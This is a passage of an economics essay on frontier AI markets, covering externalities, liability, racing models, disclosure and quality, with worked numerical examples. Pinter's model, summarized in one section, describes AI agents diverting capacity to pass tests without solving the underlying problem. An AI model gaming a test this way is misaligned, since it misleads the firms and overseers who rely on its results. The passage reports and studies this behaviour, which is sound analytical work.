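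In the worked example, one more small unit of capability for a buyer of type θ would be worth θ to the buyer and would cost the monopolist 2θ − 2. Withholding it therefore loses 2 − θ in gains from trade but saves outsiders h. These amounts need not be equal, because the loss depends on how buyers' tastes vary and the saving depends on what people can do to others with the model. If types ran only from 1 to 1.2, for example, market power would reduce average capability by 0.1. With h still at 50 cents, average capability would be 0.4 too high.

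Market power also reduces the capability of the wrong versions if the most capable ones do most of the damage. Suppose each unit of capability above 1 does $1 of harm and capability below 1 does none. The efficient level is 1 for every buyer. The monopolist gives the half of its customers who value capability most more than that, up to 2, and gives the other half less, although their versions are harmless. In Dall'Ara and Sartori's model, where copies cost nothing to make, market power reduces the capability of the best version too, but again by an amount that does not depend on the harm.

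The textbook section *Market Structure and Externalities* explains that a competitive market always produces too much external harm, while a less competitive one may produce too much or too little. The usual remedy, a tax equal to the damage, is therefore less reliable when competition is weak. If the monopolist in the example had to pay 50 cents for each unit of capability, it would supply 2θ − 2.5 and turn away a quarter of its customers, and net surplus would fall from $0.50 to $0.42. The economist James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that taxing a polluting monopolist can reduce welfare. In the example, the full tax raises net surplus only if h is above about 76 cents.

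### Harm that users cause to others

So far, the assumption has been that a unit of capability does the same damage whoever holds it. With misuse, though, most users harm nobody and a few do great damage. Hay and Spier's *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2004) studies products such as guns and lawnmowers, whose users may injure others by accident or on purpose. In its model, both the manufacturer and the user can take precautions, buyers can see how safe the product is, and the market is perfectly competitive.

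Hay and Spier find that users alone should be liable if they can afford to pay for the harm they cause. Users will then take care, and will pay extra for a safer product because it reduces the damages they expect to owe. Users who cannot afford to pay take too little care, buy too much and demand too little safety. When all buyers are alike, the best form of strict liability makes users pay what they can and the manufacturer pay the rest.

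AI misuse often resembles the second case. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers may have little money and may never be caught. Hay and Spier note that a low chance of being held responsible has much the same effect as a lack of assets.

Making the manufacturer pay for harm can make society worse off when buyers differ in how much they value the product and how much harm they do. In Hay and Spier's numerical example, a product costs $10 to make. Harmless buyers make up 99% of the population and value it at $12.99. The other 1% value it at $310.01 and each do $300 of harm. No buyer can pay damages. If the manufacturer is not liable, the price is $10, everyone buys, and society gains about $2.96 per person. If it is liable, the average harm of $3 raises the price to $13, and the harmless buyers leave. Only the harmful buyers remain, so the price rises to $310 and almost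 all of the gain disappears.

This calculation counts the harmful buyers' own enjoyment as a benefit. Hay and Spier acknowledge that how to treat a criminal's gain is debatable. If that enjoyment counts for nothing, selling to everyone loses 14 cents per person and selling only to the harmful buyers loses $3.10. The liability rule is still the worse of the two, but not selling the product at all would be best.

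The problem is similar to the one in Spence's model, because liability adds average harm to the price, but the price should reflect the harm done by marginal buyers. A ransomware gang that expects millions of dollars will tolerate a much higher price than a student, so liability would drive away the student and keep the gang. A spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message might leave before the student does. When harmful buyers are more price-sensitive, Hay and Spier find that making the manufacturer pay the shortfall is better than holding only users liable.

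They assume that manufacturers cannot tell the two groups apart. AI developers sometimes can, at least roughly. Anthropic attempts this with its application process for Mythos, which lets it withhold dangerous capabilities without raising the price for everyone else.

Liability can also make products too safe. Suppose some customers can pay damages and others cannot. A manufacturer would like to charge solvent customers less, since it will not have to pay for the harm they cause, but insolvent customers would then claim to be solvent. In Hay and Spier's model, competing manufacturers respond by selling solvent customers an excessively safe version, which insolvent customers do not want. The customers who care most about safety therefore get too much of it, whereas Mussa and Rosen's monopolist gives such customers the efficient amount.

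A regulator could also require safety features or fine users who cause harm. *Selling a Single Item with Negative Externalities* (2019) compares these approaches for harm to third parties. If all users are equally effective at preventing harm, the best policy is to regulate only the product when that effectiveness is below a cutoff. Above the cutoff, fines alone do better than product regulation alone. The cutoff depends partly on what buyers will pay and how much profit the seller must keep, so it may not be the point at which users become better than the producer at preventing harm.

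### Racing to be first

Developers also choose how quickly to increase capability. If safety research needs time, a capability that would be acceptable in five years may arrive too soon.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Safety reduces the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

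Above a critical market size, firms race to build AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. In the policy school's account of the research (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose winning is worth 50 to a firm and a catastrophe costs it 100. A firm that races alone causes a catastrophe with probability 30%, so it expects 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5. If two firms race, the probability rises to 40% and each has a 30% chance of winning safely, so each expects 0.3 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −25. A firm that stays out while its rival races still faces the 30% risk of catastrophe and expects −30, so it joins, even though both firms would be better off if neither raced.

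### How much a common rule might slow a race

The largest differences in speed come from a model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). It covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each devote a fixed share of their computing power to capability research and 5% to safety research. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so when progress is slower, developers have more of it at each level of capability. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future business of all three.

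The developers also compete for a commercial prize. The developer that arrives first is not certain to win it, but a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a given rival by 2.5.

Let V be the reduction in accumulated risk from one more month of delay. If a common rule set the same pace for everyone to maximize their joint profit, it would keep adding months as long as V was at least r, the monthly discount rate. A developer acting alone accepts another month only if

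V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, κ measures how much a month's lead helps in the contest, and π is the prize's share of the industry's future value. The first term is Nr, not r, because each developer counts only its own share of the loss that its speed threatens to cause. The second is the reward for taking the prize from rivals. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, so a racing developer requires a reduction of about 8.3% to wait another month, 33 times what the common rule requires.

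| Case | Length of the period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 15 | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 28 | 53% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

The figures for three racing developers are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to match. The model therefore provides no evidence that developers are racing at this speed or that catastrophe is likely. It shows how much difference a common rule would make if these assumptions were true.

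The results depend on the assumed risk. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and Gan's formula gives a period of about 48 months instead of 69. If the probability at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes developers race at the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report median probabilities of 5 to 10%. Gan reasonably argues that the model's figure should be higher than unconditional estimates because it assumes a full-speed race, but the results do not apply if the true risk is near those medians.

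The common rule maximizes the developers' profits, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for society either. The rule ignores what customers would gain from earlier progress, which would favor a faster pace, and what other people would lose in a catastrophe, which would favor a slower one.

Existing market power may lead a developer to hold capability back, but the prospect of winning market power gives it a reason to hurry. In the model, if the prize were a quarter of the industry's future value instead of half, with κ unchanged, racing developers would cut capability research from 50% to about 8% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 49%.

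Developers that become safer may also speed up. If safety research were 25% more productive and developers kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But Gan finds that racing developers would respond by doing more capability research, so the probability would fall only to 66%.

Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slowed to the pace the rule would set, the others would cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe would be 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model a credible commitment by one firm should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' responses depend on the size of the prize, and a small act of restraint may make them speed up.

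### When rivals can respond to each other

Developers in Gan's model choose a pace once and keep to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change pace at any time, so each can slow down on the understanding that the other will too.

In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In the simplest version, that risk is a constant hazard λ. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

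A firm that races gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than one that keeps pace with safety. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is smaller than this, racing pays even when both do it, and the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown from a tied start at the safety threshold. If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing down reduces the firm's profit growth by (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. Racing by both firms therefore remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

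With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the firms may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do, though both would earn more by keeping pace. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability development, and the leaders of other American AI companies soon voiced support. Companies in this middle range would have a selfish reason to make such statements. This fits Bueno de Mesquita's remark in UChicago Harris that support for industry-wide rules need not be public-spirited.

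Hidden capabilities make cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival sees a new model only when the developer deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret during the lag and build a lead that it keeps even after its rival starts racing. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.75, their formula implies that the firms can keep pace with safety only if the lag is at most about 0.27 time units. If the hazard is 0.6, the limit is about 0.09.

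Greater openness does not help if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, because the firms would race anyway. It is unnecessary above the upper cutoff, where they can sustain the slower pace however long the lag is. For hazards between the two cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten the lag.

The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. They may therefore race when the risk to themselves is acceptable, even though everyone else would lose far more in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down under a wider range of conditions if they counted some of others' losses.

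### When more AI can reduce the harm

Even a large external harm does not always mean that a market uses too much AI. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents pursue both the firm's profit and a high score on an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The more capacity they divert to that task, the more likely an economy-wide loss becomes.

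With one sector, the market can invest too much. In Pinter's example, firms install a capacity of 1.0 when the best level is about 0.86. Each firm takes wages and the risk of a common loss as given. But when all firms add capacity, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. The extra diversion raises the risk for everybody.

With two sectors, the market can invest too little in one of them. Suppose a final product needs both software and devices, and agents divert 61% of capacity in software but only 0.25% in devices. Extra capacity in devices makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so agents in software return some capacity to useful work. In this numerical example, total diversion falls and welfare rises.

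About 94% of that gain comes from price changes rather than lower risk. Pinter also tries 27 combinations of the agents' reward weights. Expanding the second sector raises welfare in 25 of them but reduces total diversion in only 14. The exception disappears when the two goods are close enough substitutes, because scarcity in one sector then raises its price too little.

These numbers are also illustrative. Pinter asked several AI models for plausible values in the one-sector case, and their central answers implied little diversion, but these are not measurements. The investors in the model are firms that use AI, not frontier developers. The model is relevant here mainly because it implies that the harm from extra capability may depend on which industry uses it.

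### How much of the harm developers bear

Developers bear some of the harm that their models cause. Victims may sue, customers may leave, and a large enough catastrophe would hit the developer too. Each of these gives a developer some reason to hold capability back.

Liability deters a developer only up to the value of its assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls an injurer judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully. A developer worth $1 trillion that risks causing $10 trillion of damage would face at most a tenth of the loss. The paper reports strong evidence of this problem in environmental liability, along with evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

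Liability may also change prices more than behavior. Tsoy finds that making the developer liable can raise its investment in safety directly but lower it indirectly, and which effect is larger depends on the kind of costs. In one case, the developer's investment and profits stay the same, and it charges its business customers higher fees.

Full liability may be too much for a developer with market power, even one that can pay. In the worked example, when h is $1, net surplus per buyer is zero if the developer bears none of the harm, 12.5 cents if it bears all the harm, and highest, at 14.8 cents, if it bears two thirds. When h is 50 cents, making the developer bear any of the harm reduces net surplus, because market power already keeps average capability at the right level.

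Reputation restrains a developer only if its customers care about harm to strangers. Amir and colleagues report that many consumers avoid the products of known major polluters. But they also cite evidence that surveys overstate what people will pay for greener products, and that people will pay more if the product also benefits them, for example through better health or taste. Similarly, a company may avoid a developer whose model has caused a public scandal, but is less likely to pay extra to protect people it will never deal with.

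The weakest of the three replies to the racing models is that a catastrophe would also hurt the developer, since the models already include that harm. A catastrophe destroys every developer's future business in Gan's model and ends both firms' profits in Fudenberg and Koh's. Developers in both models may still race, because each ignores its rivals' losses and hopes to gain from being ahead.

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether people develop AI more safely when they face more of the risk themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development at different levels of private risk. They made fewer unsafe choices when that risk was highest, but the regression estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. A rival's unsafe choice in the previous round predicted a participant's next unsafe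 choice much more strongly than private risk did.

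## Whether better information raises quality

In the hidden-safety example, a credible audit led the developer to raise its agent's safety from 0.4 to 1, which suggests that giving everyone more information would make AI safer. But economists have found cases in which better information leaves buyers worse off, and one in which it makes sellers careless. Most of these cases are about prices, not quality, so they are weaker arguments against safety disclosure than they first seem.

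### When buyers find out what they need

Mussa and Rosen's buyers know how much they value quality, but many AI customers do not. A law firm may have to try a stronger model for a month before it can tell what the extra capability is worth. Mensch, Ravid and Thereze (2026), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Costly Information*, add this kind of learning to Mussa and Rosen's model. Events happen in this order:

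1. The seller offers a menu of qualities and prices. Neither the seller nor the buyer knows the buyer's type, θ.
2. The buyer reads the menu and chooses how much to learn about θ. Learning more costs more.
3. The buyer picks the version that looks best given its new estimate of θ, or buys nothing.

Because the buyer sees the menu before learning, the menu affects how much is worth learning. Nobody would pay to find out which of two nearly identical versions suits them. If the seller wants the buyer to end up with either a low estimate, θ₁, or a high one, θ₂, the versions meant for them must differ by enough:

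q(θ₂) − q(θ₁) ≥ γ[c′(θ₂) − c′(θ₁)].

Here γc(θ) is the cost of reaching the estimate θ, c′ is the slope of c, and γ measures how costly learning is overall.

This hypothetical example uses the paper's formulas. Suppose the law firm's θ is equally likely to be $2 or $3, and a version of quality q costs q²/2 dollars to supply. Forming an estimate of θ that is d dollars from the average of $2.50 costs the firm γd²/2 dollars.

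| Cost of learning (γ) | What the firm learns | Quality it buys | Seller's profit | Firm's surplus after learning costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | its exact type | 1 or 3 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| 1 | its exact type | 1 or 3 | $2.25 | $0.63 |
| 2 | nothing | 2 | $2.25 | $0.75 |
| 4 | nothing | 2 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | nothing | 2.25 | $2.81 | $0.28 |

If learning is free, the seller offers a quality of 1 for $2 and a quality of 3 for $8. A firm that knows its θ is $3 gains $1 from either version, so it gains nothing from knowing θ. If learning costs anything, the firm would rather buy the cheap version without checking. Mensch and colleagues describe this as a threat to learn less, and it hurts the seller, which earns more on the better version. When γ is 1, the seller has to cut the better version's price to $7.50. The cut is worth 25 cents to the firm on average, twice the 12.5 cents it spends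 on learning. A smaller cut would not be enough, because the firm could save money by investigating less thoroughly. The seller's profit therefore falls, and the firm does better than if learning were free.

When learning is expensive, the seller prefers to sell a single version to a firm that has learned nothing. Such a firm values a quality of 2 at $5 on average. At a price of $5, it would gain nothing by buying without investigating, so when γ is 2 it would pay to investigate and not buy if θ turned out to be $2. Because of this threat to learn more, the seller has to lower the price to $4.25. When γ is 4, the threat is weaker and the price rises to $4.50. From here on, the seller's profit rises with the cost of learning and the firm's surplus falls.

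The same threat lowers quality. A firm that has learned nothing values another unit of quality at $2.50, so the efficient quality is 2.5. The seller supplies only 2, because a better and more expensive product would give the firm more reason to investigate and so require a bigger discount. Mussa and Rosen's seller would supply 2.5, because the firm has no private information.

Mensch and colleagues prove that no buyer gets more than the efficient quality given what it has learned. Every buyer gets strictly less, except that the buyer with the highest estimate may get the efficient quality if it is certain that it has the highest possible type. In the example, a γ of 6 or more rules out this exception.

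The distortion at the top can also come from the seller's influence on what buyers learn. Suppose the seller makes two versions slightly more alike, so that buyers learn a little less. Low estimates rise and high estimates fall. The seller earns more from a buyer whose estimate has risen. If the menu was already the best one for the seller, the seller must earn less from a buyer whose estimate has fallen. The paper shows that this happens only if that buyer was getting less than the efficient quality.

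The results require the cost of learning to be an average, over the estimates the buyer might reach, of a cost attached to each estimate. The proof that profit falls when the cost of learning is low also requires a finite number of types, virtual values that rise with θ, and, for every type but the lowest, a virtual value above the marginal cost of the first unit of quality. Under these conditions, the buyer's surplus may rise or fall at first, though it always rises with only two types. There is no general result for intermediate learning costs, and profit does not always simply fall and then rise.

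They prove non-monotone effects on profit and buyer surplus, not on quality. In the example, average quality is 2 for every γ in the table up to 4 and rises to 2.25 when γ is 9. If a free tool helped the firm choose a plan and lowered γ from 1 to 0, the firm would lose 12.5 cents and both versions would stay the same.

The model also explains little about hidden risk, because it assumes that buyers see the quality of every version and learn only about their own taste. A month's trial of a chatbot fits this assumption, but a test of how often an agent deletes files does not, because it tells buyers about the agent's quality.

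### When everyone learns how good the product is

*The Value of Information About Product Quality* (Schlee, 1996) models a monopolist and customers who are equally unsure how good the product is and see the same public information. The firm always prefers more information, but its customers may not, because the firm can change its price in response. Customers always gain if demand and costs are linear, but they may lose if the firm has increasing returns to scale or if its marginal cost curves upward steeply enough.

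Suppose an AI agent costs $10 to supply and is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Buyers' values for a dangerous agent are spread evenly from $5 to $15, and each buyer would pay $5 more for a safe one. Without a public test, the developer charges $13.75 and sells to 37.5% of buyers. With a test, it charges $15 for a safe agent and sells to half of buyers, or $12.50 for a dangerous one and sells to a quarter. Per potential buyer, average consumer surplus rises from 70 to 78 cents and average profit from $1.41 to $1.56.

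Customers gain here because good news leads to more sales when the product is worth more, and bad news costs them sales only when it is worth less. Kuwahara (2026), in *When Public Information Helps Consumers*, works out exactly when the gain is larger than the loss, for a seller with constant marginal cost. Write φ(θ) for virtual value and r(θ) for the gap θ − φ(θ). More public information never hurts consumers as a group if and only if

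φ′(θ) + r(θ)φ″(θ) ≥ 0

for every type that could become the marginal buyer. Evenly spread types satisfy this condition. Under a mild technical assumption, so does any market in which the monopolist sells to a small enough share of buyers.

The condition can fail when many buyers have middling types and most of them purchase. In Kuwahara's example, full disclosure lowers consumer surplus, but the loss works out to less than 0.01%. Schlee's cost conditions could produce larger losses. One of them may apply to AI, since a developer that pays for training once has increasing returns to scale.

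With two sellers, the effect on prices may matter more. Carnehl, Sobolev and colleagues (2025) study a third party that publishes information about two competing products. If buyers don't know which product is better, the firms have to compete on price. A public ranking helps buyers choose but lets the firms raise prices, and in this model consumers always do best without one. A public ranking of AI developers by safety might also let them raise prices.

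In all of these models, sellers cannot change the quality of their products. The models show that information may make a safe product more expensive, but they don't show that it makes products less safe. They also leave out people who don't buy the product, who stand to gain from better information. If the dangerous agent in the example also harms these people, the public test cuts that harm by a third, because 25% of buyers use the agent instead of 37.5%.

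In Schlee's model the firm always wants more information, but developers sometimes refuse even free audits. Ottaviani and Prat (2000), in *The Value of Public Information in Monopoly*, reach a result similar to Schlee's for a seller that offers a menu to a single buyer. The seller prefers to commit in advance to publishing information that tends to be good when the buyer's value is high. A developer's position is different if it expects a bad result, faces lawsuits over it, or has customers who are unaware of the risk. Such a developer might support a public testing program before it trains a model and oppose publication once it has seen the results.

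### When inspectors catch more

A seller may take less care when inspectors get better at detecting carelessness. *The Quality of Information and Incentives for Effort* (Moav and Neeman, 2010) shows how this can happen when sellers rely on their reputations. Some sellers in the model are incompetent and always make bad products. Competent sellers can make a good product by paying for extra care. Buyers cannot judge a product before they buy it, so they base what they pay on whether the seller passed its last two inspections.

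The strength of a seller's incentive is the highest cost of care at which competent sellers would still always take it. Suppose half of all sellers are competent, a good product is worth $1 and passes inspection 90% of the time, and sellers value next period's income at 90% of today's. The paper's formula then gives these results:

| Chance that a bad product passes | Highest cost of care that sellers will bear |
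|---|---|
| 50% | $0.23 |
| 30% | $0.43 |
| 10% | $0.67 |
| 5% | $0.52 |
| 1% | $0.21 |

Better inspection raises quality up to a point and then lowers it. When bad products pass only 1% of the time, a single pass almost proves that a seller is competent. A seller with one pass and one failure can still charge 90 cents, compared with 50 cents when bad products pass 10% of the time. A seller that passed its last inspection can therefore let quality slip. When good products almost never fail, one failure almost proves that a seller is incompetent, so a competent seller that fails has little reason to keep trying.

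This reversal occurs only if buyers remember at least two inspections. If they remember only the latest one, better detection always strengthens the incentive to provide high quality. Longer records can weaken that incentive, for the same reason that very accurate inspections do. According to Moav and Neeman, a fine for failing an inspection does not remove the problem unless it is large enough to drive sellers out of the market.

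The real-world evidence Moav and Neeman review is mixed. When Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades, inspection scores rose and fewer people went to the hospital with foodborne illness. But a study of American day care found that requiring more inspections lowered the quality of family day care, measured by staff per child, and a British study found that school inspections slightly lowered exam results. They also point out that American workplace inspections fell by about 14% from 1991 to 2000 while violations fell by about 48%. That is weak evidence, since many other things could have made workplaces safer over those years.

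Frontier AI is probably still on the rising part of the curve, where better information raises quality. Anthropic overlooked one serious incident in its own records for months, which suggests that inspection does not reliably catch careless work. Developers also replace their models often. If buyers think they can learn little about a new model from an old one's record, the developer has a reason to demonstrate quality with each release.

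A more immediate risk is that producers may avoid cases that would lower their scores. Moav and Neeman cite research showing that American doctors subject to report cards tended to turn away severely ill patients. Similarly, an AI developer might improve its published results by avoiding difficult tests.

### When false claims become more costly

A regulator can also make information more reliable by punishing false claims. In *False Advertising*, Rhodes and Wilson (2017) ask how harsh the penalty should be. A monopolist in their model knows whether its product is good or bad, and either claims it is good or admits it is bad. Buyers cannot check the claim, but they know the penalty for lying and work out how often a seller would lie.

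In their numerical example, good and bad products are equally likely and cost nothing to supply. Buyers' values for a bad product range evenly from $0 to $1, and each buyer values a good one at $1.50 more. A penalty of $1.25 per potential buyer ends all lying. The good product then sells for $1.50 and the bad one for 50 cents, and buyers gain 31 cents each on average. If the penalty is only 75 cents, a seller with a bad product lies half the time. Buyers trust claims less, so the price of any product called good drops to $1. Buyers then gain 41 cents each on average, 30% more than when nobody lies.

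Lying hurts the buyers it persuades to overpay for a bad product, but it also makes every claim less credible and so lowers the price of good products. In this example the lower price matters more. Rhodes and Wilson find that ending false claims is often best for buyers when the bad product is especially harmful or unsafe. If the bad product in the example were worth $10 less to every buyer, the best rate of lying would fall from 50% to about 5%.

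People who never buy the product don't benefit from lower prices, and they may suffer more harm because lying helps the seller sell bad products. In the original example, an honest seller with a bad product sells it to half of potential buyers, while one that lies half the time sells it to three quarters on average.

Rhodes and Wilson then let the seller pay to turn a bad product into a good one. The seller upgrades whenever that costs less than the penalty for lying, but once the penalty is high enough to end lying, raising it further leads to no more upgrades. If upgrade costs are spread evenly between $0 and $2, raising the penalty from 75 cents to $1.25 raises the chance of a good product from 37.5% to 62.5%. Buyers now prefer the harsher penalty, which raises their average gain from 34 cents to 36. In other cases they still prefer some lying, usually because a harsher penalty would lead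 to few extra upgrades. In this model, a harsher penalty never makes a good product less likely, even when it hurts buyers.

### An experiment with AI buyers

These models assume that buyers make good use of what they know. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 330 people recruited online. Each participant made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or a photograph showed skin cancer. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents.

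The experiment had a 3 × 2 design, with 50 people in each of six groups. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and participants saw either no information about the systems or an accuracy rating for each. The rating was only partly informative, because every good system rated high but so did a third of the bad ones. Another 30 people, the full-disclosure benchmark, faced nine bad systems and also saw a rating of each system's training data, which let them identify the good one with certainty.

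Accuracy ratings helped people choose better systems but did not make them delegate significantly more often. Participants with ratings earned 36 more coins per ten decisions when three systems were bad and 24 more when six were bad. When nine were bad, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance.

The ratings almost entirely offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, from three to six. The accuracy expected from random choice helps explain why. With three bad systems and no ratings, a system picked at random is right 67.5% of the time. With six bad systems and ratings, a system picked at random from the highly rated ones is right 65% of the time. With nine bad systems, three of the four highly rated ones are bad, and the figure drops to 34%.

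People with full information delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them about a fifth of what they could have earned by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as reasons.

Difficulty understanding the information is probably not the main cause. Full disclosure helped participants avoid bad systems when they delegated. In a different experiment, *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025), buyers who knew the quality of two competing products chose the better deal 87% of the time in one version and 98% in another. People may be better at choosing between two products than at deciding whether to trust a machine over themselves.

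In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants' choices did not affect the number of bad systems or the cost of using them, and no seller could improve a system or manipulate its rating. The experiment therefore tests buyers, not developers. It suggests that even a rough label can shift use toward better systems, which would give a developer some reason to improve its own. But accuracy is easier to put on a label than the chance of a rare, serious failure.

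### Which information, given to whom

The effect of information on safety depends on what it is about and who can act on it.

| Information | Who receives it | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| How useful the product would be to a particular buyer | That buyer | No clear direction |
| How much each buyer would pay for reliability | Developer | Up in cheaper versions, where the developer can vary reliability by customer |
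| How often the product harms its own users | Buyers | Up, unless inspections are already so accurate that reputations hardly change |
| How often the product harms outsiders | Buyers | Little change |
| How often the product harms outsiders | Courts and regulators | Up, if they can make the developer pay or restrict sales |
| How the product fails | Developer | Up, if the developer bears enough of the harm to make a repair worthwhile |

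Giving developers more information about buyers would improve reliability, but a developer that could recognize each customer's type would keep all the gains, as with the hobbyist and the bank.

Buyers have little reason to ask about harm to strangers, so regulators who want that information will probably have to require it. Wan and colleagues found that the subjects companies disclose least about include how people use AI models after release and what effects that use has. The researchers do not expect market forces to make companies more open about many of the subjects on which they are most secretive.

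## Whether frontier developers behave like monopolists

Whether a seller with market power supplies too little quality depends partly on its rivals. In American cable television, where economists have measured how market power distorts quality, local monopolies often supplied too much quality.

### Cable companies and their satellite rivals

*Quality Overprovision in Cable Television Markets* (Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum, 2019) studies American cable companies from 1997 to 2006. Most had a local monopoly on cable, but satellite companies were starting to win over their customers. The data cover 3,931 local cable systems, some for several years.

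Crawford and colleagues measured the quality of a package by adding up its channels, with more weight on channels that cost more to carry. A single number works fairly well here, because a better package contained every channel in the cheaper ones. They then worked in three steps:

1. They used prices, quality and market shares to estimate what households would pay for better packages.
2. They assumed that each cable company had chosen its prices and quality to maximize profit, and worked out what its costs must have been for those choices to make sense.
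3. They calculated the prices and quality that a planner would have chosen to maximize total surplus, with the same number of packages.

If prices had stayed the same, the planner would have raised the quality of the cheapest packages by 55% and of better ones by 7%. This fits Spence's result that a seller always supplies too little quality at a fixed price. But if the planner could also have changed prices, it would have lowered the quality of the cheapest packages by 23% and of the best by 55%, and cut their prices by 33% and 74%. Consumer surplus would have more than doubled, and total surplus would have risen by 17%.

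In areas with three packages, for example, the best one cost $61 a month on average. The planner would have offered a package with less than half that quality for about $15.

In the 2018 draft of the paper, Crawford and colleagues found that quality was too high in about 20% of markets with one package, 85% of those with two and 95% of those with three. When they removed satellite competition from the model, quality became too low in most markets, as Mussa and Rosen would predict. In Evansville, Illinois, the quality of the better of two packages was about 80% above the efficient level with satellite competition and almost exactly efficient without it.

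Their preferred explanation comes from a 1989 paper by Champsaur and Rochet, who showed that a monopolist may supply too much quality when its customers can turn to a better product. Satellite packages usually had more channels than cable ones. A cable company could improve its packages to win customers back, and it had little reason to fear a response, because satellite companies set their prices and channels nationally.

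### Why it matters whether a rival is better or cheaper

A hypothetical example shows how different rivals change what a developer sells. As before, a hobbyist will pay $1 per unit of capability, a bank will pay $2, and a version with capability q costs q²/2 dollars to supply. There are as many hobbyists as banks. Suppose both would also pay $1 for the most basic version, which has capability 0.

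One possible rival sells a model with a capability of 3 at its supply cost of $4.50. Another is an open-weight model with a capability of 0.6, which anyone can run for 18 cents.

| Rivals | Hobbyist's capability | Bank's capability | Bank's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | $5.00 |
| Better model | 1 | 2.5 | $3.50 |
| Open-weight model | 0.6 | 2 | $2.98 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | $2.50 |
| Efficient level | 1 | 2 | |

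The better rival would leave the bank with a surplus of $2.50, so the developer has to offer at least as much. It could sell the bank a capability of 2 for $2.50, but hobbyists would then gain 50 cents by buying the bank's version. If it instead sells the bank a capability of 2.5 for $3.50, the bank is just as well off and hobbyists gain nothing by switching. The developer therefore sells the bank more capability than is efficient.

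The open-weight model forces the developer to charge the bank less, but the bank still gets the same capability. Hobbyists now get a capability of at least 0.6, whoever supplies it. With both rivals, everyone gets the efficient capability, because the hobbyists' alternative is now good enough that the bank's version no longer tempts them. Other numbers could give a different result.

The cable study is a limited guide to AI for three reasons. Satellite companies did not respond to individual cable companies, but AI developers watch each other closely. The study also leaves out fixed costs, such as the cost of training, and harm to outsiders. Such harm would make excess capability a bigger problem in AI than excess channels were in cable.

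The same competition could raise safety if customers could see that a rival's model was safer. If they can't, a developer has more reason to match its rivals on capability than on safety.

### The market in late 2026

A frontier developer faces both kinds of rival. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind.

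The leading companies' positions are not secure. In April, OpenAI told investors that its early spending on computing power gave it an advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). But Bloomberg also described Anthropic as gaining ground, and OpenAI had good reason to emphasize its strengths to investors.

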